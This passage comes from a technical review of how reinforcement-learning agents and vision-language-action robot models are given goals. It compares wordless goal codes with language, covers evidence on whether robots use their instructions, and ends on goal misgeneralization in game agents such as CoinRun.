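2. MineCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on videos of Minecraft, compares each patch of the agent's view with the word "cow" and with a list of other things common in the game.
3. The comparison yields a probability for each patch that it contains a cow. Together these make up the map.
4. The policy receives the map and the view, but no words.

They compared this policy with three others. One received MineCLIP's text vector for the target's name, another received its text vector for the whole instruction, and the third received a one-hot code. All four policies used reinforcement learning with the same rewards. Each trained on four instructions, either for hunting or for harvesting, and the table gives average success rates over four training runs.

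| Test | Map | Vector for the name | Vector for the instruction | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, training targets | 50% | 17% | 16% | 17% |
| Hunting, new targets | 48% | 12% | 12% | Not possible |
| Harvesting, training targets | 76% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Harvesting, new targets | 41% | 17% | 20% | Not possible |

The hunting results are hard to interpret because the policies that read text had barely learned to hunt the training animals. The harvesting results are more informative because all the policies did about equally well in training. On new targets, the map, a code without words, was at least twice as good as either text vector, even though both kinds of input came from the same pretrained model.

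The map from MineCLIP already showed the policy where the cow was, whereas a policy given the text vector had to learn how a word's vector relates to the appearance of the thing it names, from only four instructions. Hill and colleagues' agent also generalized negation badly after learning it from six words, and much better after 100. So Jiang and Lu's results don't show how the text vector would compare with the map if the policy were trained on thousands of names, or if its pretrained weights already connected names with images, as in a VLA.

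The map also omits the verb, so "hunt a cow" and "milk a cow" produce the same map, and a policy that receives only the map can't distinguish the two tasks. Jiang and Lu avoided the problem by training separate policies for hunting and harvesting, and they acknowledge that their method loses some of the generality of language.

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers used an even plainer code, a white box over the target on a black background. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to reach for and grasp five objects, then tested it on three others. The arm succeeded 13% of the time on the training objects and 20% on the new ones when the goal was a one-hot code, 62% and 28% when it was a photograph of the object, and 89% and 90% when it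 was the box.

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to come within 10 centimetres of an object. Arms that received a box marking the object succeeded on 99.9% of attempts, both for the 15 training objects and for five new ones. Arms that received CLIP's vector for a description of the object learned poorly in the same amount of training. Arms that received the object's coordinates, a formal code, did nearly as well as those given the box, succeeding on 98.9% of attempts for training objects and 98.8% for new ones.

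Boxes and coordinates generalize so well because they contain nothing about what the object is. A banana and a toy duck in the same place produce nearly the same input, so the part of the policy that processes the goal gets familiar input even when the object is new. But these codes can express very little. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the box covers the whole cup when the task may require its handle.

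Drawing a box around an object also requires locating it. In the simulations just described, the program drew each box from the object's known position. When the pretrained detector Grounding DINO drew the boxes from a text description instead, the arm in the study by Wang, Bellinger and colleagues grasped new objects 82% of the time if they were alone on the table, and 67% with two other objects present. Success on new objects fell below 30% when the detector also drew the boxes during training. Shahriar and colleagues got better results with the same detector on a real arm. Their policy, trained in simulation, reached familiar objects on 96% of attempts and unfamiliar ones on 92%, although the researchers counted any attempt that came within 15 centimetres as a success.

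The user of such a robot still types "rubber duck", and a model pretrained on images and text interprets the phrase. The mask experiments are good evidence that the policy moving the arm can do without words, but they provide little evidence about whether the whole system can.

### Combining goals by calculation

A formal code can express a goal like "something red that isn't a mug", which a box can't. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) introduced a method in which the agent combines goals by simple arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on whether a network has learned to recombine their parts. The method applies to tasks in the same world that differ only in which final outcomes count as success.

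Suppose a robot has learned two tasks by reinforcement, fetching anything red and fetching any mug. An ordinary value function estimates the reward the robot can expect if it acts as well as possible. For the first task, that estimate might be based on fetching a nearby red bowl, and for the second, on fetching an even closer blue mug. Neither function contains the information that a red mug would satisfy both tasks, so no combination of the two can recover it.

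The algebra instead uses an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which estimates the reward for taking action a in state s and then going on to outcome g, whether or not the task rewards that outcome. During training, a large penalty for ending anywhere other than g keeps the estimates for different outcomes separate.

In this example, the robot is three steps from a red mug, one from a blue mug, two from a red bowl and four from a blue bowl. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and fetching the right kind of object adds 1. The columns "Red" and "Mug" below show the values the robot has learned, assuming it takes the best first step towards each object. The other columns are calculated from these two.

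| Outcome | Red | Mug | Red and mug | Red or mug | Not mug | Red and not mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Blue mug | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | **0.9** | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Red bowl | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| Blue bowl | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

"And" takes the smaller of the two values in each row, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" needs two reference functions, one for a task in which every outcome counts as success and one for a task in which none does:

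Q̄(not mug) = Q̄(all) + Q̄(none) − Q̄(mug).

For the blue bowl this gives 0.6 + (−0.4) − (−0.4) = 0.6. The robot then chooses the outcome with the highest value (in bold) in the column for its current task. It fetches the red mug for "red and mug", and the blue mug for "red or mug" because that is nearest.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, these calculated values equal the ones the robot would have learned by training on the combined task. Two basic tasks yield 16 logically distinct combinations, and three yield 256. The researchers also tried the method with neural networks in a simple video game. An agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without more training.

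This is the clearest case of an agent without language pursuing new goals on request. It does so reliably because the designers wrote the rules for combining goals. But the agent has already practised reaching every outcome involved. The robot can fetch the red mug for "red and mug" because it practised reaching that mug during both basic tasks. If it first meets a red mug in the test, the calculation has no values to work with unless the underlying network can generalize to that mug. Hill and colleagues' wordless agent faced this harder problem when it had to collect combinations of colour and shape it had never collected before.

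The algebra covers only how a task should end. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "eventually", "always" and "until". "Put the mug in the sink, then turn on the tap, and never touch the stove" becomes

eventually(mug in sink AND eventually(tap on)) AND always(NOT touching stove).

A reward for this goal depends on what has already happened, which the current camera image may not show. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) handles this by rewriting the formula as the agent acts. Once the mug is in the sink, the first part shrinks to "eventually(tap on)", so the goal input always contains what remains to be done. Agents trained on randomly generated formulas could follow new ones, including some longer than any in training. Here the network did have to learn to use the code's structure, and it learned this without any English.

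In the master's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, Hamm (2026) tried to test whether English adds anything to a formal code by giving a simulated arm the same facts as either a sentence or a list of true and false conditions. However, the design can't separate the effect of the goal format from that of pretraining, which could favor the sentences. CLIP encoded the sentences, while the conditions were entered as plain zeros and ones, and the part of the policy shared by both versions had first learned from goal images that CLIP had encoded.

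### Goals made of predicates

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) tested a formal code on a far larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their agents acted in XLand, a set of computer-generated 3D worlds containing ramps, platforms and movable objects. Each goal combines predicates, which are simple conditions such as being near a purple sphere or having a black cube on the floor, using "and", "or" and "not". The agent receives the goal as symbols and earns a reward whenever the goal is true.

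Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents then earned at least some reward in every test game that the program generated, except a few that were impossible even for people. They also earned reward in some games that the researchers wrote by hand, such as versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

Earning some reward is a weak test of generalization, especially because of how the agents earned it. The researchers observed that an agent in an unfamiliar game would often move things around until the goal happened to become true, then stop. To do this, it had to recognize success but did not have to know beforehand how to achieve it. The researchers also did not train a comparison agent on the same games with goals in English or in a code that could not be broken into parts. XLand is evidence that broad goal generalization is possible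 without natural language, but it is unknown how much of that generalization came from the predicates and how much from the huge variety of games.

Someone who thinks language helps by giving goals a structure could cite XLand as support. Its goals have a vocabulary and a grammar, and each combination is true or false of a given world. Colas and colleagues' argument from shared parts relies only on this structure, so the parts don't have to be English words.

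Andreas and colleagues argue that nobody has to design the basic terms of natural language. That argument doesn't apply to XLand, because its designers chose every predicate and wrote a program to check it. The agents couldn't receive a goal about a wobbly tower or a tidy room unless someone first wrote a rule for "wobbly" or "tidy". Calling the predicates a language would also greatly weaken the claim that language helps, since almost any code with reusable parts would then count as a language.

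The more useful distinction is between having a way to combine parts and having an open-ended supply of parts whose meanings people already share. English provides both. XLand's predicates and the Boolean algebra also provide a way to combine parts, but none of the formal codes provides such a supply.

### Attaching language to a finished policy

If words provide only the second benefit, a policy may not need them while it learns to act. The designers could train it on wordless goals and later add a translator that turns words into those goals.

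In *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) proposed an agent that first learns to reach goals that aren't expressed in language. In their implementation, a simulated arm moves blocks, and each goal specifies which blocks are close together and which are on top of others. A separate network then learns from descriptions of how the arrangement changed. Given a sentence and the current arrangement, this network generates goals that fit the sentence, and the agent pursues one of them.

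A sentence such as "put the red block next to the green one" usually fits several arrangements. A policy that reads the sentence directly tends to settle on one of them. A generator that translates the sentence into target arrangements can produce several, so if the agent fails at one, it can try another. The generator can also learn new words without any change to the policy.

This design still needs somebody to describe examples. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) removed that requirement in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*. They trained a simulated humanoid to reach target configurations of its body, with no text at all. When a user types a description of a pose, the system proceeds in two steps:

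1. It searches for a configuration c whose picture best matches the text ℓ, according to a pretrained vision-language model: c* = argmax_c score(picture of c, ℓ). Pictures from several angles help, because a pose can look right from the front and wrong from the side.
2. The policy moves the body into configuration c*.

This system did better on new descriptions than policies trained by reinforcement learning on many text-described tasks. Its policy had never received a sentence, so its success on new descriptions depended on a vision-language model that could judge the pictures and on enough practice at reaching configurations of every kind. A multi-task policy has to learn both skills at once from the tasks its designers included.

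Both designs count against the claim that a policy must learn from language to pursue goals stated in language. They are also what supporters of the interactive view would predict, since the skills came from acting and the words only selected among them. But much of the difficulty lies in that selection. For "look like you're waiting for a bus", the vision-language model has to encode what people at bus stops look like, which the policy never has to learn.

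The translation also loses whatever the wordless goal can't represent. A target configuration can represent a poured glass of water, but it can't represent "pour the water slowly", because pouring slowly and pouring fast end in the same state. Myers and colleagues report the same weakness in GRIF, whose image code represents only the start and the end. A policy that receives the sentence itself could in principle respond to "slowly", but one that receives only a final state would need a richer kind of goal, such as a sequence of states or a formula in temporal logic, however good the translator is.

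## Whether trained models use the instruction at all

Comparing language with other ways of encoding goals makes sense only if the policy's behaviour depends on the encoded goal it receives. Suppose a robot is told to "put the mug in the sink" and does so. It may be following the instruction, or it may have learned that a mug on the counter always goes in the sink. A policy that ignores the instruction and uses a visual shortcut like this will succeed wherever the scene suggests the right task, so its success there isn't evidence that language helped it generalize.

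### How much an instruction can add to the scene

Let v be the scene, l the instruction and a the recorded action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, start from the information that the instruction adds about the action for a policy that already sees the scene:

I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v).

Here H(l | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, measured in bits, and H(l | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains given the action as well. This remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so

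I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v).

Suppose that in one kitchen scene the recordings contain four equally common tasks. Then H(l | v) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the four tasks require different actions, seeing the action reveals the instruction, and the instruction adds the full 2 bits. In another kitchen, 95% of the recordings show the mug going into the sink and 5% show a bowl going into the cupboard. The uncertainty is then

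−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

If every recording of a scene shows the same task, the instruction adds nothing.

The same quantity limits how much a policy can lower its training loss by using the instruction. If training minimizes −log π(a | v, l), the lowest possible average loss is H(a | v, l) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it, and the difference is I(a; l | v). In the second kitchen, using the instruction can lower the loss by at most 0.29 bits per recording, and a policy that always puts the mug in the sink is right 95% of the time. Many VLAs minimize a squared error instead, so these figures don't apply to them exactly, but those models also gain little from an instruction that the scene already predicts.

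The proof concerns the data, and it is an assumption that training on that data will produce a policy that ignores the words. When the scene and the instruction both identify the task, a policy can fit the recordings equally well by relying on either one, and the bound doesn't determine which policy training finds. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity in *CAST* and state that they are assuming a larger value leads to better instruction-following.

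Evidence suggests that training data alone don't determine whether a model uses its instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with the angles swapped. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of trials. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, although it completed the requested task only 10% of the time. Both had learned from recordings in which the camera angle fully predicted the instruction, so the difference must come from their architecture, pretraining or optimization.

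Robot datasets tend to have little variety in their language. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets were linguistically unique. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a recording has many images and actions but only one instruction. But neither fact establishes that H(l | v) is small, because a dataset with only four distinct instructions would still have an H(l | v) of 2 bits if people had recorded all four tasks equally often in every scene.

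### Taking the instruction away

Lian and colleagues measured how much a model can do from the scene alone by comparing a VLA trained with the instructions hidden to one that received them. They ran the comparison on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of tasks that researchers often use to fine-tune and test VLAs.

| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
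|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has one task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share a scene, so the instruction can provide at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the task. A policy that chose one of the ten at random would succeed about 10% of the time, almost exactly the success rate of the model without instructions.

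In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings. The model without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with instructions. They call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In a visually different simulator, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, while a similar VLA with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time, so this experiment is only weak evidence that ordinary VLAs ignore language.

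All three experiments show what a model can do from the scene alone. They don't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them, because they didn't test such a model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did, in *When Vision Overrides Language*, by removing the instruction at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Without the instruction, all three scored about 10% or less on the Goal suite.

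Part of the loss may have occurred because the models had not been trained on blank inputs. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to a modified version of π0 with a generic command such as "do something". The model still succeeded on 96.2% of attempts in the Object suite but only 5.4% in the Goal suite.

An unrelated sentence can also lower a model's success on tasks it could identify from the scene alone. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the instructions with random sentences, and π0.5's success on the Spatial suite fell from 98.8% to 66.4%. So the words affect what the model does, but the correct instruction may not be what selects the movement, because a wrong sentence could disrupt a movement selected from the scene.

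### Changing the request but not the scene

Rewording an instruction is a poor test of whether a policy uses it, because a policy that ignores language will also ignore the rewording. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop. But when they changed the requested object to another in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots often carried out the original task.

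Newer models handle reworded instructions better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on the language changes in LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a different model. *RoboSeed* cautions that its result doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. Neither score measures whether the robot would fetch a different object on request.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to test whether trained models use the instruction. It contains 50 new but feasible instructions for LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%, but it completed the original training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the original one in 78.6%.

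Some of these instructions involved objects the robots had never handled, so a lack of skill could explain some failures. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene. Average success across three models on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore kept the robots from doing some tasks they could do. But they still failed most of the time without it, so they also lacked some of the necessary skill.

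Jiang, Cao and colleagues controlled for skill more closely by requesting only visible, reachable objects. In simulation, every object the robot could handle also appeared in its training data. The team tested two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future images as well as actions.

| Model | Setting | Moved to the requested object | Moved to the original object |
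|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots usually completed the original task, so the failure was goal misgeneralization rather than a lack of skill. Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these could identify the requested object with high accuracy. The models had therefore encoded the new instruction, but that information rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

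### When the instruction triggers a memorized movement

A policy can also depend on the words too much. If each instruction in training always accompanies the same movement, the policy can learn to produce that movement whenever it receives the instruction, wherever the objects are. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. The robot carried out a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks in 69% of trials, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and moved without a coherent plan in 4%. In some trials, a changed instruction led the robot to carry out another task from its training, which a policy that ignored language would not do.

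The robot still used vision to adjust its reach when Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres. But when they swapped the target with another object, it often went to the target's old place. In nine trials they did both, and each time the robot tracked the wrong object, the one now in the target's old place.

Swapping objects alone can't distinguish this failure from a visual shortcut, because both send the arm to the old place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, therefore kept the scene the same, requested an object that had stood somewhere else in its own training recordings, and noted where the gripper first closed.

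| What guides the arm | Where the gripper closes | Models that mostly did this |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | On the scene's usual target | OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA |
| A place memorized with the instruction | Where the requested object stood in its own recordings | π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 |
| The requested object in the current image | On the requested object | None |

In Jiang, Cao and colleagues' scenes, π0.5 usually went to the original target instead of the requested object, which suggests a visual shortcut. But in some scenes, that target may have stood where the requested object had stood in its own recordings, so the robot could have been using the instruction to go to a remembered position. Recording only which object the robot approached can't distinguish the two explanations.

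Zhang and colleagues then traced how the instruction affects π0.5's movements. The instruction can act through the image, when the model uses the object's name to find the object and moves the arm there, or it can feed directly into the part of the model that generates actions. They blocked each pathway in turn over 200 trials in which the target had moved. With neither pathway blocked, the robot reached the target 29 times. It never did with the image pathway blocked, and did so 64 times with the direct pathway blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the robot reached the target in 199 of 200 trials.

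π0.5 uses the instruction to locate objects, but the same instruction also biases the arm towards a memorized place. The conflict doesn't show in familiar scenes because the object is already at that place. π0 fails in the same way, but for a partly different reason. It never reached the moved object, whichever pathway was blocked, which suggests that it had lost the ability to find objects by name.

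### Adding examples that make the words matter

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, which raises H(l | v). Recording robots is expensive, so Glossop and colleagues generate the missing examples from existing recordings:

1. A vision-language model receives images from a recording, such as one of a robot driving straight along a walkway. It proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed at that point, for example "turn right at the orange table".
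2. It also outputs the simple command that this requires, such as "turn right".
3. A small policy, trained only on simple commands, generates the matching movement.
4. The algorithm attaches this movement to the recording as an alternative ending and trains the VLA on it with the new instruction.

If the walkway starts with one instruction and the method adds three equally common alternatives, H(l | v) rises from 0 to 2 bits. In tests with 27 instructions in three environments, a VLA trained this way outperformed one trained on the original data by 27%. Glossop and colleagues also say this doubled the success rate, so the figure is presumably in percentage points. They also report a 27% gain for a robot arm working among distracting objects.

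Chen and colleagues add the opposite kind of example, in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, so a movement memorized with the instruction fails in training. In simulation, they mirror or shift a scene, transform the recorded movement to match, and keep the new movement if it succeeds. They also train the model on each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update. With both changes, π0.5's success after objects exchanged places rose from 36% to 59%. The added examples accounted for most of this gain, and the paired updates added 2 to 5 points in three of the four suites. On a real arm, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. Both the varied demonstrations and the paired updates may have contributed to this gain.

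More data of the same kind helped much less. When Chen and colleagues varied the amount of original data from 25% to 100%, success with exchanged objects or changed requests stayed at least 34 points below success on the training tasks. The added scenes also had to look different from the originals. Mirroring scenes front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

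*RoboFollow* (2026) tested models in scenes designed to require the instruction. The models' performance still fell sharply after small changes, and existing remedies were not enough. However, the controls covered only the number of demonstrations, the wording and the length of training. They did not test the variety of layouts, which accounted for most of the gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments when objects were exchanged.

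### Strengthening the effect of the words

Other remedies start from the recordings that researchers already have. Several rest on Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into two parts:

π(a | v, l) = p(a | v) · p(l | a, v) / p(l | v).

The prior p(a | v) is how likely each action is in the scene, ignoring the instruction. The likelihood p(l | a, v) is how well the instruction fits the action. In the second kitchen, the prior is 0.95 for the mug and 0.05 for the bowl. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl in the cupboard", with a likelihood of 0.01 for the mug action and 0.9 for the bowl action. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0095 for the mug and 0.045 for the bowl, so the bowl action gets a probability of 0.045 / 0.0545 ≈ 83%. A policy with a visual shortcut behaves as though both likelihoods were equal, so it chooses the mug 95% of the time.

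Xu and colleagues train the two parts in succession, so their model first learns which movements are possible in a scene and then learns to choose among them using the instruction. They report that it generalizes better than existing methods to new instructions, objects and environments. Lian and colleagues train both parts together and add a term that rewards the model when its representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict. This raised the success rate in the simulator mentioned earlier from 55.2% to 66.5%.

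*APT* applies the same factorization by training the action module before introducing instructions. It was tested on a pick-and-place task with random layouts and instructions, so the robot couldn't infer the task from the scene. The early training raised success from 56% to 84% for new objects and from 66% to 92% for new containers. Success with familiar objects also rose, from 88% to 98%, so the robot became somewhat better at the task in general, but it improved more with new objects and containers.

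The evidence from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with swapped objects and changed requests, is less clear. *APT* and Zhang et al. both compared the method with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. The table averages success over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Change | π0.5, tested in *APT* | APT, tested in *APT* | π0.5, tested by Zhang and colleagues | APT, tested by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
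| Different object requested | 1% | 33% | 30% | 31% |
| Objects exchanged | 25% | 32% | 32% | 19% |

In *APT*'s own tests, the method has a large advantage when the request changes. That advantage almost disappears in Zhang and colleagues' tests, mainly because π0.5 scores much higher there. Differences in set-up may explain this, since Chen and colleagues report that they had to correct how the benchmark delivers instructions to the model. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the pick-and-place results are the better evidence for APT.

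Strengthening the effect of the words can also strengthen memorized movements. In *APT*'s tests, Lian and colleagues' method did much better than π0.5 when the request changed, averaging 23% over the same three suites, but it reached only 8% when objects had changed places, compared with π0.5's 25%. Fang and colleagues' method adjusts the action as the robot runs. It compares the action a model predicts with the instruction to the one it predicts without it, and exaggerates the difference:

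a_new = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), with ω > 1.

On LIBERO-CF, this raised the rate at which π0.5 completed the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the prediction without words. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the version that needs no extra training on the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the alphabet soup was moved, the robot reached it in 5 of 50 trials instead of 21. Most of the time it grasped the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

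Zhang and colleagues' method amplifies the instruction's effect through the image and suppresses its direct effect on the action. Without further training, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with exchanged objects. When the request changed, the average success rate over three suites rose less, from 29.6% to 34.3%.

Gerigk and colleagues instead use a method they call task scrubbing, which makes the scene a less reliable clue to the task during training. They add a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features. Training improves the classifier while changing the visual features to make the task harder to predict. Because the visual signs of the task keep changing, the instruction becomes the more stable guide.

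When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the two camera angles, task scrubbing raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48%, and the robot no longer attempted the task that matched the angle. On a real robot whose training had linked each task to a cup colour and a background, one model's success rate rose from 0% to 100% after they broke that link. Results for π0.5 were less reliable. One of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success on the training combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

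All of these experiments involved only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly by checking performance on the exchanged combinations, and they say nobody yet has a reliable way to set it from the training conditions alone. A designer who doesn't know which visual clue will mislead the robot couldn't tune the method this way.

### What the success of VLAs still shows

A model can reach 99.6% on LIBERO-Object without instructions, so high scores in familiar scenes aren't evidence that goals generalize through language. Good performance in a new room or with reworded instructions isn't evidence either if the objects in view suggest the task. *CoT-WAM* found that written descriptions had a small effect on LIBERO-Plus, but that result may understate the value of language, since a benchmark can't measure it fully if most scenes indicate the task.

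Results from scenes with several possible tasks are better evidence that a model uses the instruction. In π0.5's drawer test, a policy that ignored the instruction would usually have picked the wrong object. *BC-Z*'s robot likewise had other objects on the table when it followed new sentences. The small agents that learned to push balls or walk to named objects could get many different instructions for the same scene and earned reward only for doing what the instruction described, so they can't have learned to recombine words while ignoring them.

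Most of the failures also come from models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of demonstrations. Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that this fine-tuning changed the models' internal representations from grouping situations by object to grouping them by scene. A model trained on many tasks per scene therefore might not ignore language, but the failures do show that knowing words from pretraining doesn't guarantee that a robot will act on them.

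They also give no reason to prefer wordless goals to sentences. The derivation doesn't depend on l being a sentence, so a list of attributes or a one-hot code would be just as redundant if each scene had only one goal. Agents that use hindsight relabelling are less prone to this problem. They reach many different outcomes from the same starting state, and each outcome becomes a goal in training, so the goal can't be predicted from the scene alone.

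## Whether words settle which goal is learned when training is ambiguous

An agent can use its instruction and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a robot learns what "pick up the red one" means from reward alone, and the red object in every training scene is also the only mug. The robot earns the same reward whether it looks for red things or for mugs, so the word "red" is as ambiguous as the reward. Words can help only if they carry information that these rewards lack. That information might come from other tasks, pretraining or a person who knows the intended goal.

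### What reward leaves undecided

Suppose an agent must touch one of four objects, and in every training episode the correct object differs from the other three in colour, shape and texture. The agent could be learning to find the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal G after the agent has observed the rewards D:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / P(D).

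The prior P(G) is the probability of the goal before training, and the likelihood P(D | G) is the probability of the observed rewards if G is the true goal. All three goals predict every reward perfectly, so each has a likelihood of 1. For colour and shape, this gives

P(colour | D) / P(shape | D) = (1 / 1) × P(colour) / P(shape).

The table works through an example with invented priors.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Probability after training |
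|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the odd colour | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Touch the odd shape | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Touch the odd texture | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Anything else, such as touching the nearest object | 0.50 | About 0 | About 0 |

Training rules out touching the nearest object as the goal, but colour is still twice as probable as shape and six times as probable as texture. A million more episodes of the same kind would not change these ratios, so which of the three goals the learner adopts depends on its initial bias. A single episode would identify shape as the goal if the odd colour, odd shape and odd texture belonged to three different objects and only the one with the odd shape earned a reward.

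The prior here stands for whatever makes a neural network more likely to learn one goal than another, such as how easily it can extract a feature from an image. Neural networks don't actually calculate these probabilities.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization allows for this ambiguity. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in a given setting without further tuning. A policy that always touches the correct object in training is therefore consistent with all three goals, and only a test where the goals call for different behaviour can reveal goal misgeneralization.

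### The goals that agents learn by default

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. Training on 100,000 different levels taught the agent to handle new obstacles, but in every level the reward was as consistent with "go right" as with "get the coin". When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

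The agent still collected many coins by accident, so the failure can be hard to see from its score. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. The small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

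The same rewards can even teach two parts of one agent different goals. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The policy learned to go right, while the critic learned to value reaching the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The critic's estimates were highest just before this wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there.

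In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so it couldn't use position as a clue. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had a strong bias towards colour over shape. The training rewards fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, so neither choice was an error by that standard.

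An agent can learn a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

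Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world where the agent was rewarded for collecting apples and penalized when monsters caught it. Shields gave no reward, but they protected the agent from monsters. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present. When tested in 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, but this evidence about the right goal was too weak to overcome the bias. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

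### Training an agent to explain the right answer

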